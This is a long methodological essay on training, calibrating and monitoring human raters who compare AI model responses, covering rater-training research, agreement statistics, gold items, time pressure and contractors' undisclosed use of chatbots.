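Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, found that warning raters about errors such as the halo effect made their ratings less accurate. Raters had learned to give lower scores and to vary them more from one quality to the next, whether or not the employee deserved it. An employee who is good at everything should get high scores throughout, but a rater who has just heard about the halo effect may lower a few of them anyway.

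A developer could easily make the same mistake when warning raters about polish. Raters who hear that people overrate long, confident responses may start to prefer short, hesitant ones without checking either kind more carefully. They would judge the cycling pair correctly but then reject a long response that was correct. The employee studies didn't involve model responses, so this is only an analogy, but it is a good reason not to rely on a list of biases as training.

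In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead. It teaches raters what good and bad performance look like, so that they all judge by the same standard. In *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Gorman, Jackson and colleagues describe a typical session of about 45 minutes. The trainer defines each quality, such as leadership, and describes behaviour that would earn different scores. The raters then watch a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others. They rate the person, see everyone's ratings on a whiteboard and discuss them. Finally, the trainer gives the target score for each quality and explains it.

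Gorman and colleagues combined data from four earlier studies, in which 471 students rated videos of two executives, one weak and one strong, each meeting a subordinate in a role-play. Frame-of-reference training had been given to 302 of the students. The others heard the definitions and watched a general video about assessing performance. The two groups gave the strong executive similar ratings, but the untrained students rated the weak one higher on five of six scales. The difference between the executives accounted for 54.6% of the variation in the trained students' ratings and 33.5% in the untrained students' ratings.

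This is promising for developers, who need raters to notice bad responses. However, the researchers chose videos in which good and bad behaviour was easy to see, whereas the error in response A is hard to see. The study also used only two videos, and the untrained group did not practise on one, so practice alone might explain the result.

Some evidence suggests that practice matters. McCusker and Hauenstein argued in *Rater training* (2017) that earlier studies had made training look good by comparing it with weak alternatives. They used a more demanding comparison, tested parts of the training separately, and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

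Reviews of the wider research also favour frame-of-reference training. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four training strategies, including rater-error training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The size of the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. It was among the largest when they measured whether raters ranked people correctly on each quality, which is close to what a rater does in a preference comparison.

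But "accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on. For Gorman and colleagues' videos, the experts were three graduate students with an average of three years' experience, who rated the executives separately and then agreed on common scores. The studies therefore show that people can learn an expert's standard in under an hour. This is what a developer needs when raters judge tone. It helps them judge facts only if the experts have the facts right and the raters can apply the standard to errors nobody has pointed out.

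### Choosing the practice items

Raters also learn from practice which answer to expect. Le and colleagues tested this by varying the mix of correct answers in the practice items. Workers saw a search and a product, then labelled the product as matching, not matching, off topic or spam. Someone searching for an iPhone probably doesn't want an iPhone case, so the case counts as not matching. In the real task, 82.67% of the results were not matching. Of the 255 workers who came to the task, 116 passed the practice stage.

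| Share of practice answers that were "not matching" | Average worker's accuracy on the real task | Share of non-matching results labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Individual accuracy was highest when the practice mix was closest to the real one, but this is weak evidence for realistic practice, because a worker who labelled every result "not matching" would have scored 82.67%, better than the average in any group. The published averages also imply that workers in the top and bottom rows recognized about the same share of the matching results, roughly 62% and 61%. Workers in the bottom row seem to have learned to say "not matching" more often without getting better at recognizing matches.

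When Le and colleagues took a majority vote on each result, the group with the most balanced practice did best, at 87.67%, compared with 85% for the group with the most realistic mix. They attribute this to workers who expect one answer missing the items that don't fit it. The difference is small and comes from groups of 25 and 17 workers who passed the practice stage, so it only weakly supports balanced practice.

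Practice pairs could also teach raters to judge by polish. If the better response is the better written one in three-quarters of the pairs, raters will find that going by the writing usually works. As in a qualification test, making the better response the worse written one in about half the pairs prevents this without teaching raters to distrust good writing.

It is harder to decide how many practice responses should contain an error. If only 5% do, as might be realistic for a strong model, a set of 40 will contain about two, which isn't enough to learn from. If most responses do, raters may go on expecting errors and raise false alarms in their real work. A sensible compromise is to begin with many errors and finish with a batch that resembles the real work, although Le and colleagues didn't test this.

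### One calibration round

Suppose six raters have finished their individual practice. They each judge the same 20 pairs alone, because someone who has just heard a confident colleague may adopt that colleague's judgment. A moderator then lists the pairs on which they disagreed.

Three raters chose A in the cycling pair and three chose B. One rater who chose B shows that 60 km in three hours is 20 km/h, and the others accept it. The moderator adds an instruction to work out any numerical answer before reading the responses, but the guidelines don't need a rule about average speeds.

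The raters also disagreed about a pair in which both responses correctly give 20 km/h, but only one shows the working. Calculation can't settle this, so the developer has to decide whether users should see the working. The moderator then adds the decision to the guidelines, with the pair as an example.

The six raters then independently judge 20 new pairs, because the old ones would mostly test whether they remembered the meeting. If they still disagree about showing the working, the new rule is probably unclear, and they need another round.

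The main weakness of this procedure is that the moderator picks items for discussion based on disagreement. If all six had chosen A, the group would never have discussed the cycling pair. To catch shared mistakes, the moderator has to include some gold items, whose answers are fixed in advance, and discuss any that the whole group got wrong.

Discussion can also make a judgement worse. A rater who correctly chose B could give in to five colleagues who chose A. This is unlikely when the rater can prove the answer in one line, but more likely when the dispute is about a drug interaction and the five colleagues are more senior. Asking everyone to write down their evidence before the meeting gives the lone rater something specific to cite.

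Published projects vary in how much of this procedure they follow. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of models that give investment advice, comes close to the full cycle. Experts revised a draft guideline, and two annotators independently labelled a pilot set. The researchers used the annotators' disagreements to refine the guideline and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable.

As a check, two people who had not helped develop the guideline used it to label 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.9 on the logic of the advice and 0.78 on its realism, where 1 is perfect. The original pair's agreement on other material was 0.75 and 0.71. Thirty conversations are too few to show that the newcomers were better, but the result suggests that the guideline contained what the group had decided, so later raters could learn those decisions without having been at the meetings.

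A Salesforce project, described in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), held only one trial round. Three contractors scored the same five recorded sessions with a voice assistant on eight qualities, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator. They agreed on how to interpret unclear parts of the scoring guide but didn't change its descriptions of each score. They kept only informal notes, which would have given little guidance to a rater who joined later. They then scored all 209 sessions. Without a second trial round, the researchers couldn't check whether the meeting had worked before the real scoring began.

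The time calibration takes helps explain why projects take shortcuts. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked the errors that automated judges had flagged in records of AI agents at work. Three people labelled the same 15 records before dividing up the rest. Each record took each person about 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the task, so the group spent about 15 to 22.5 hours in total to get labels for 15 records.

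### Settling disputes in the Thomson project

Thomson Reuters uses calibration to produce answer keys as well as to train people. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this for its own language model. Experts annotate the material independently, reconcile their differences as a group, with a neutral person breaking ties, and update the guidelines. They also work through a batch with many borderline cases, since easy cases would reveal few gaps in the guidelines.

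The answers that the experts reach together become the reference, instead of a majority vote on their original answers. This helps when one person has noticed something the others missed. If only one rater in ten did the division, that rater would lose a vote but could show the others the calculation in a discussion. This works only if the others are willing to change their minds and the tie-breaker knows enough to follow the argument.

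Mistakes in this reference can spread, because Thomson Reuters also uses expert annotations to check its automated judges. If the experts agree on a wrong reading of a tax rule, an automated judge that applies the rule correctly will look unreliable.

### Seven reviewers before and after a workshop

Badawi and colleagues measured raters' agreement with experts before and after calibration, in a study of whether chatbots that give mental-health support encourage people to rely on the chatbot instead of thinking for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a 20-item scoring guide that covered, for example, how directive a response is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology studied the guide, practised, and scored a calibration set independently. They then attended a workshop on their disagreements and did another round.

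| Reviewer | Matched the experts before | Matched the experts after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 4.6 points, but that leaves out reviewer 7, whom the researchers dropped for low agreement. With all seven reviewers, the average is 3.8. Dropping a weak rater is good practice, but the higher figure overstates the workshop's effect because it excludes the one reviewer the workshop didn't help.

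An appendix states that the two rounds used different calibration sets, so the reviewers weren't just remembering answers from the workshop. But if the later set was easier, everyone's score would have risen without any learning, and there was no comparison group that skipped the workshop. Each reviewer gave about 400 ratings per round, so one person's score could also change by up to about six points by chance. Practice in the first round may have helped too.

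The most convincing sign that the workshop had an effect is that the reviewers' scores became more alike. The scores of the six who stayed spanned 12.9 points before the workshop and 6.7 after. Most of the gain came from those who had started furthest from the experts. Calibration should produce this pattern, but people with unusually low scores also tend to do better next time by chance alone.

Badawi and colleagues spent $10,528 on human evaluation, including $4,000 to write the manual, calibrate the experts, and run the reviewers' training and workshops. This preparation brought the reviewers into closer agreement with three experts on matters such as empathy, where expert opinion may be the best standard available. The study didn't test whether a workshop helps raters find false claims.

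### Agreement beyond chance

After the workshop, the six reviewers matched the experts on 73.3% of the yes-or-no items, such as whether a response was directive. This sounds respectable, but two people who answer at random would match half the time, and two people who nearly always answer "no" would match much more often. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

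κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare responses labelled A and B, and each chooses A 70% of the time. If their choices were independent, they would both choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both choose B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. If calibration raises their agreement to 88%, kappa rises to 0.71.

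Kappa is especially useful when errors are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 responses but have only one flagged response in common. They both pass 91, so they agree on 92% of the responses. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. A manager who saw only the 92% would think the raters were well calibrated, even though they agreed on just one of the nine responses that either of them flagged.

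Kappas from different studies aren't always comparable. For scores on a scale, Badawi and colleagues and *ShiJianBench* used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close. On a scale with *k* points, two scores *d* points apart earn a credit of 1 − *d*²/(*k* − 1)². Scores one point apart therefore earn 0.75 on a three-point scale and 0.97 on a seven-point scale. Weighted kappa still corrects for chance, but it can be high on a seven-point scale even if the raters rarely give exactly the same score.

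A high kappa, like high simple agreement, doesn't mean that the raters are right. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and both always choose the longer response. If the longer response is A in 70 pairs, each rater chooses A 70% of the time, so chance agreement is again 0.58. They agree on every pair, so their kappa is (1 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 1. If the longer response is wrong in 40 pairs, both raters choose the wrong response in those 40, and they choose the correct response in the other 60 only because it is longer.

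Now suppose a third rater checks every pair and is always right. This rater agrees with the other two on only 60 pairs. If long responses are wrong equally often in either position, the third rater's kappa with each of them is about 0.17. A moderator who looked only at kappa would send the third rater for more training, and if the training raised it, the project's only accurate rater would have become less accurate.

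## Checking raters' work after they qualify

A rater who did well on the test and in the calibration meeting may still get careless after a few hundred comparisons, or come across kinds of mistakes that the training didn't cover, so developers and vendors keep checking raters' work during paid tasks. They hide gold items among the ordinary tasks, show a rater some pairs twice, give the same pair to several raters, and have reviewers go over some of the results. They also record how long each task takes, ask for written reasons, and add attention checks, such as a response that plainly belongs to a different prompt.

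Nearly all of these checks catch raters who click at random, but they are much worse at catching raters who read everything and then choose the more polished response. In the example below, each pair has one correct response, which is also the more polished one in 70% of pairs. The rater who checks the facts is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes at random.

| Check | Clicks at random | Goes by polish | Checks the facts |
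|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a response to the wrong prompt | 50% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Gives the same verdict when a pair comes back | 50% | 100% | 82% |
| Agrees with a colleague who goes by polish | 50% | 100% | 66% |
| Finishes within a tight time target | Always | Usually | Sometimes |
| Gets gold items right, with the usual mix of pairs | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Gets reversed items right | 50% | 0% | 90% |

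A rater who judges responses by their polish scores better on consistency across repeated pairs, agreement with other raters, and speed than a rater who checks whether the responses are correct. Only gold items, whose correct ratings are already known, rank the more careful rater higher. The difference is largest on gold items where the more polished response is the worse one.

A rater can pass an attention check by reading the response without verifying anything in it. Repeating a pair is useful mainly if the vendor swaps the order of the responses, which exposes a rater who always picks the one on the left. Timing data exposes a rater who judges two long responses in 20 seconds, but long times are harder to interpret because the timer keeps running when a rater takes a break.

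### Gold items in the daily queue

Hidden gold items work because raters don't know which tasks are being checked, so in theory they have to take care over all of them. But as with a short qualification test, when there are only a few items the result depends heavily on luck. Suppose a rater judges 200 pairs a week, ten of them gold, and has to get at least eight of the ten right. A rater whose accuracy has slipped from 90% to 70% still has a 38% chance of passing, and one who has stayed at 90% has a 7% chance of failing. Waiting four weeks and requiring at least 32 out of 40 cuts those chances to 11% and 2%, but by then the weaker rater has made about 150 more wrong judgements than the better one.

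Raters may also learn to recognize gold items. Verified answers are expensive, so vendors have a reason to reuse them. Raters can spot a reused item if colleagues have discussed it or if it contains a kind of mistake the current model no longer makes. They can then look up the facts on those items and skim the rest.

A rater's score also depends on the quality of the answer key and the instructions. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a worker for the Google contractor GlobalLogic described having to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using documents that didn't cover the range of responses raters saw. If 4 in 100 answers in the key are wrong, a rater who is always right will score 96% and miss that target. A rater for another vendor, Telus, said the company scored him weekly on quality-control tasks but trained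 him only on ordinary cases.

Some kinds of feedback leave no room for gold items at all. When ChatGPT shows users two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer, OpenAI hasn't worked out the answer beforehand. For this situation, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then looking at how often each user prefers the stronger one. Their formula is

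P(user prefers the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's response, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for someone whose choices follow everyone else's. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, η is 0.5. The developer has to know μ, because a result of 60% also fits a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6, or a very inattentive one (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

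This is a clever way to find people who aren't reading the responses, but it can't distinguish between the other two raters in the table. If the stronger model's response is the more polished one in 70% of pairs, a user who always picks the more polished response gets a perfect η of 1.

### Second raters and reviewers

Overlap doesn't need an answer key either, so it is easy to run on every kind of prompt. How a vendor handles disagreements matters more than how many it finds. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for the 2025 Guardian investigation, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them said that when two raters disagreed about a response from Google's AI, they met to settle it, and that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing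 their answers".

Calibration meetings carry the same risk, but here the pressure also makes the check unreliable, because the final record shows two raters in agreement. A vendor could avoid this by keeping both original verdicts and sending the evidence for each, without names, to a third person who knows the subject.

Reviewers can catch problems that don't show up in a count of agreements, such as an ignored instruction or a written reason that doesn't fit the score. But a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to accept a reason because it sounds sensible. A well-written explanation can then get more credit than it deserves, just as a well-written model response can. Asking raters for a calculation or a link to a source helps, provided the reviewer checks it.

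Reviewers may also know less than the people they review. A former Outlier contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down the contractor's work on business questions. Appeals took effort, so managers advised raters to raise their averages by doing more good tasks instead. A fairer test would have reviewers judge a random sample of pairs before seeing the first rater's verdict. This costs about as much as a second rating, which is probably why a quick read of the first rater's work is more attractive.

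### Raters who let a chatbot decide

A rater can now use a chatbot to produce a verdict and a plausible reason for it in seconds. Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator in 2023 who ran several accounts and was already having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria. The annotator, whom the blog post *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026) quotes, said he worked fast and got high marks for quality.

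Veselovsky and colleagues made an early estimate of how common the practice was the same year, by paying crowd workers to summarize texts. According to Equity Mates' *The People Paid to Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work to AI*, they studied 44 workers and estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work. *Some Crowdworkers Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Data* adds that the sample was only 46 summaries, and that other tasks may be harder to automate because summarizing is laborious for people but easy for a language model. The percentages therefore can't be carried over to rating, but the study suggests that simple detection rules are unfair. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the summaries, but the estimate implies that AI wrote only 15 to 21 of the 46. A vendor that rejected every summary with pasted text would have thrown out at least 20 that people had probably written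 themselves.

By June 2026, Matthew Sparkes had reported in New Scientist that several whistleblowers described paid trainers using chatbots to do their work. A forum post by Infrapink quotes two workers, apparently from that article, under the names Alice and Bob. Alice said that she told the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. Bob used AI against the rules at Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others. He looked through screenshots that a program called Hubstaff took of workers' desktops at random intervals, a check that raters could easily evade by using a chatbot on their phones.

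The most detailed account is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One contractor said that vendors dismiss people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

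These accounts leave little doubt that vendors have a problem with raters using chatbots, but they come from a handful of mostly anonymous people. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many ratings come from chatbots, and counting dismissals would miss raters who, like Alice, are careful to avoid detection.

One of Cox's documents tells reviewers how to identify raters who use AI to do their work. It forbids AI detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Signs include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. This approach seems sensible for written criticism of a response. It is much less useful for a preference comparison, because a click on B looks the same whether the rater or an AI chose it, and a rater can hide fast work by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

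Undisclosed AI use makes the other checks misleading too. Gold items measure the chatbot's accuracy instead of the rater's, so a rater who contributes nothing can look excellent. Overlap is even more misleading, because the vendor can see agreement rise as the data gets worse. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time, and make mistakes independently, agree with one another in 68% of comparisons, and their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three copy one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, agreement rises to 100%, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

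The data may not always get worse when raters use chatbots to make their judgments. Strong models catch some errors that lay raters miss, as the automated judges did in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, so a chatbot's verdict may be better than a tired rater's. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* and the New Scientist article both connect raters' use of chatbots with "model collapse", in which models trained indiscriminately on generated text lose the rarer parts of what they learned. But that finding is about generated text, not ratings, and developers already use AI judges deliberately.

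The more certain harm is that the developer believes it has an independent human opinion when it doesn't. If the chatbot and the model in training share a blind spot, the ratings won't correct it. If the developer also uses the ratings to check an automated judge, the judge's ratings will seem to match people's closely when they actually match another model's.

Allowing AI help avoids this problem if the developer chooses the tool and records what it produced. The developer can also ask for the rater's own verdict first, then see how often the tool changed it and whether the change was right, which experiments can measure. Projects allow different tools. NVIDIA let its raters use a search engine but no language model, while the document that Cox obtained bans reviewers from using even Grammarly and AI translation. That ban is hard on people working in a second language, but it means the vendor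 doesn't have to decide when correcting a sentence becomes writing it.

### Time targets, training and unclear scores

Many raters say they don't get enough time to check facts. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task has two such responses, reading them takes roughly four minutes. If they contain 30 factual claims, that leaves 22 seconds to check each one, down from 52 under the old limit. Neither limit is long enough to look up every claim, but the shorter one makes it much harder to follow up even the claims that seem doubtful.

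Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, had less than a week of training. She said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then complained that she was slow, and two months later asked her to "just get the numbers done". She also entered information on subjects she didn't know, such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

Google replied that ratings help measure its systems but don't directly affect its models, as it had said in 2024 about the rule on skipping tasks. This doesn't answer the complaint about time limits, because hurried ratings measure those systems poorly. Google added that its suppliers employ the raters. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

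The union survey suggests that these complaints extend beyond one contractor. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 69% whose tasks had estimated times, more than half thought the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

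Pay rules can make a task's estimated time act as a limit. A Telus worker who reviewed videos said the company paid only for the estimated time, so someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task got paid for five. At $14 an hour, the wage two Telus workers reported, a rater who took twice the estimated time to be thorough would effectively earn $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task expired when its maximum time ran out, and the worker got nothing.

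Training was another common complaint. Only 15% of respondents called theirs highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective. In addition, 26% said they weren't paid for training time (56% among independent contractors), and 53% weren't paid for qualification tests. According to the report's summary, 87% regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Still, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

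Raters also have trouble finding out what counts as good work. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% found them very unclear. A contractor writing in The Spinoff in 2025 recalled hearing that her employer was unhappy with her speed, although her work was high quality. She knew she wasn't supposed to use all the time available, but not how the company measured speed or what she should aim for.

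The survey's organizers recruited through social media and workers' networks, after a pilot with members of the Alphabet Workers Union, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to take part. The respondents also included moderators and writers as well as raters. The percentages therefore don't reliably describe the whole workforce. Neither the survey nor Bansal's interviews measured how many errors people missed under different time limits. Conditions also vary. Journalists who worked for Outlier told Nieman Lab that their tasks involved a lot of fact-checking. Still, the accounts from several vendors are consistent with each other, and raters who lose money by checking facts probably check fewer than those who don't.

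### Retraining, suspension and removal

When a rater's scores fall, the vendor can retrain, suspend or remove them. In the same survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of its community guidelines and got it back only when a manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the loss of access.

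Suspending good raters by mistake is harmful, but some raters should be removed. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Gold items should expose this quickly. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and someone who always picks the worst response gets none. If the account is true, at least some projects use very few gold items or don't act on the results.

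Low agreement is a much weaker reason for removal, because it may single out the one person who did the arithmetic. Before acting on it, a vendor should have somebody who knows the subject examine the disputed items. If the rater was wrong, the items show what to retrain: missed reversed items suggest that the rater is going by the writing, while trouble with one subject may only mean that they need different prompts. If the rater was right, it is the other raters who need the lesson. (Whether removing weak raters also produces a better reward model is a separate question.)

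Retraining depends on telling raters what they got wrong, but vendors have reasons not to. The document that Cox obtained tells reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because evaluators who know the signs can hide them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform gives a similar reason for not explaining suspensions, which leaves honest workers unable to correct a mistake. Secrecy makes some sense for detecting cheats but much less for an ordinary factual error, where the vendor can show the rater the item, explain the answer, and replace the item with a new one.

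## Whether training helps raters catch errors

A vendor that explains a missed error to a rater hopes the rater will catch the next one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this by randomly assigning people who compare model responses to training or no training, then counting how many known errors each group finds. Calibration studies mostly measure gains in agreement, and agreement can rise while raters keep missing the same errors. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, such as telling machine-written text from human writing, searching the web, and deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

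### A few minutes of practice with GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, first measured how well untrained people recognize machine-written text. They had 780 Mechanical Turk workers each read five passages (stories, local news articles or recipes), some written by people and the rest by either GPT-3 or the older GPT-2. Workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Those who saw GPT-2's text correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a passage 57.9% of the time, while those who saw GPT-3's text were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

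The workers' explanations suggest that they relied on the wrong features of the text. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons workers gave in 150 responses about GPT-3 and human text. About 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were about what machines can and can't do, and one worker wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer". GPT-3 didn't have terrible grammar, so workers took most of its passages for human writing.

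Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 other workers one of three kinds of training before the GPT-3 task. Some read longer instructions, which said that repetition and factual mistakes were useful clues and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Others guessed whether a person or a machine had written each of three practice passages, and saw the right answer with a short explanation after each guess. The rest had the same practice passages and explanations, but saw each passage beside one from the other source and had to pick the machine-written one.

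Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the explained examples and 53% after the paired examples. Only the explained examples produced a statistically significant gain overall, and their gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. It was largest for stories (8.6 percentage points) and smallest for news (1.9). Clark and colleagues compared the trained workers with untrained workers from their earlier study rather than a new untrained group, so small differences between the two sets of workers could account for part of the gain.

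The explained examples changed what workers paid attention to much more than they changed accuracy. The share of workers' reasons that were about form fell from 47% to 33%, and the share about content doubled from 25% to 50%. These workers were still wrong 45% of the time, so a developer who saw only the change in their written justifications could overestimate how much the training had helped.

The workers in this study judged whether a person or a machine wrote each passage, which doesn't determine whether the passage contains errors, so the study doesn't prove that rater training fails. The training also took only minutes, and each worker judged five passages afterwards. The study does show that people can learn to talk about content without getting much better at judging it.

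### Catching more or just flagging more

Trained workers also labeled more passages "machine": 44% after the explained examples and 48% after the paired ones, compared with 35% for untrained workers. That alone would raise the detection rate, so a higher detection rate is an improvement only if the false alarm rate hasn't risen too.

Clark and colleagues don't list false alarms, but half the passages were machine-written, so they can be worked out:

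false alarm rate = 2 × (share of all passages called "machine") − detection rate

After seeing the explained examples, workers recognized about 50% of the machine-written passages and labeled 44% of all passages "machine", so they mislabeled about 39% of the human-written passages.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) ran a small experiment much closer to rating, because the answers were definitely right or wrong. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the second text. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of them wrong, and decided whether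 to use each answer.

In the table, a hit means that a rater labeled a machine-written passage "machine" or rejected a wrong answer. A false alarm means that a rater labeled a human-written passage "machine" or rejected a right answer.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: no training | 36% | 35% | 1 |
| Clark and colleagues: instructions | 39% | 35% | 4 |
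| Clark and colleagues: explained examples | 50% | 39% | 11 |
| Clark and colleagues: paired examples | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Puppart and Aru: brief introduction | 44% | 19% | 25 |
| Puppart and Aru: text on ChatGPT's limits | 51% | 37% | 14 |

Raters detected errors at the same rate with both kinds of examples, but they raised more false alarms with the paired ones. A developer who recorded only detected errors would miss this difference.

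In Puppart and Aru's study, reading about ChatGPT's limits made students more suspicious of its answers but not better at judging them. Students who had read about the limits rejected 7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, which could easily be chance, and 18 points more of the right ones, which was statistically significant. Suspicion didn't ensure careful reading either. One of ChatGPT's solutions calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students used its answer.

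When most responses are sound, extra suspicion adds many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 responses contain an error, raters who behaved like the group with the brief introduction would catch 22 errors and wrongly flag about 180 sound responses. Raters who behaved like the other group would catch about 26 errors and wrongly flag 350 sound responses. The developer would catch four more errors but have to deal with about 170 more false alarms.

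Thirty-six students are too few to support firm conclusions. Some may also have rejected correct answers because they wanted to solve the puzzle alone, so a rejection isn't quite the same as a false alarm. On the other hand, Puppart and Aru excluded five people who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which should have made the training look better than it was. They also cite earlier experiments, using other AI systems, in which short texts did reduce reliance on bad advice. In one of these, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text also made people less likely to reject good advice. A warning can evidently help in some settings, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

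### Longer practice with feedback

People learn more when they find out after every judgement whether they were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each participant to see the correct answer after every pair or only their overall results at the end. The group that saw the answer after every pair improved as it went along and told the passages apart correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group.

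Each pair had one human-written and one machine-written passage, so participants could improve this way only by telling the two apart, as in a preference comparison, and not by answering "machine" more often.

Feedback also seems to have weakened participants' tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, a habit that resembles judging by polish. Milička and colleagues asked participants which passage was easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the participant had found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high.

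Participants without feedback were also wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain, whereas those with feedback did much better when confident. This matters because a rater who is confident in a wrong judgement has no reason to look anything up.

But these participants probably learned how GPT-4o writes Czech. That helps them recognize its text, but it wouldn't help them catch a false date, which reads like a true one. They also took the test while they were learning, so it is unknown whether they could still recognize the text a week later.

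Feedback alone doesn't always help raters. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues had university students play a game with passages that began with human writing and usually switched to text from a language model. Players saw one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the machine-written text had begun. They were then shown who had written each sentence. They picked the exact sentence where the switch occurred 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

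The players came from two sections of an AI course. Students in the first section got extra credit for 30 minutes of play, regardless of score, and didn't improve. In the second, credit depended on points, and students also received a guide with error types, annotated examples and tips. Their scores rose over time, with a correlation of 0.42 between practice and performance. Both sections got feedback, so something else must explain the difference, possibly the guide, the incentive, or differences between the students, since the researchers didn't assign individuals at random. Full credit in the second section also required 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the average score, which is far more practice than Clark and colleagues' three passages.

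Part of the game involved finding mistakes. For example, a recipe step that mixes in cream is suspicious if the ingredients don't include any. Players did slightly better on recipes than on news or stories. Dugan and colleagues didn't report whether the guide helped more with contradictions like this or with odd phrasing, which is the important question for a developer.

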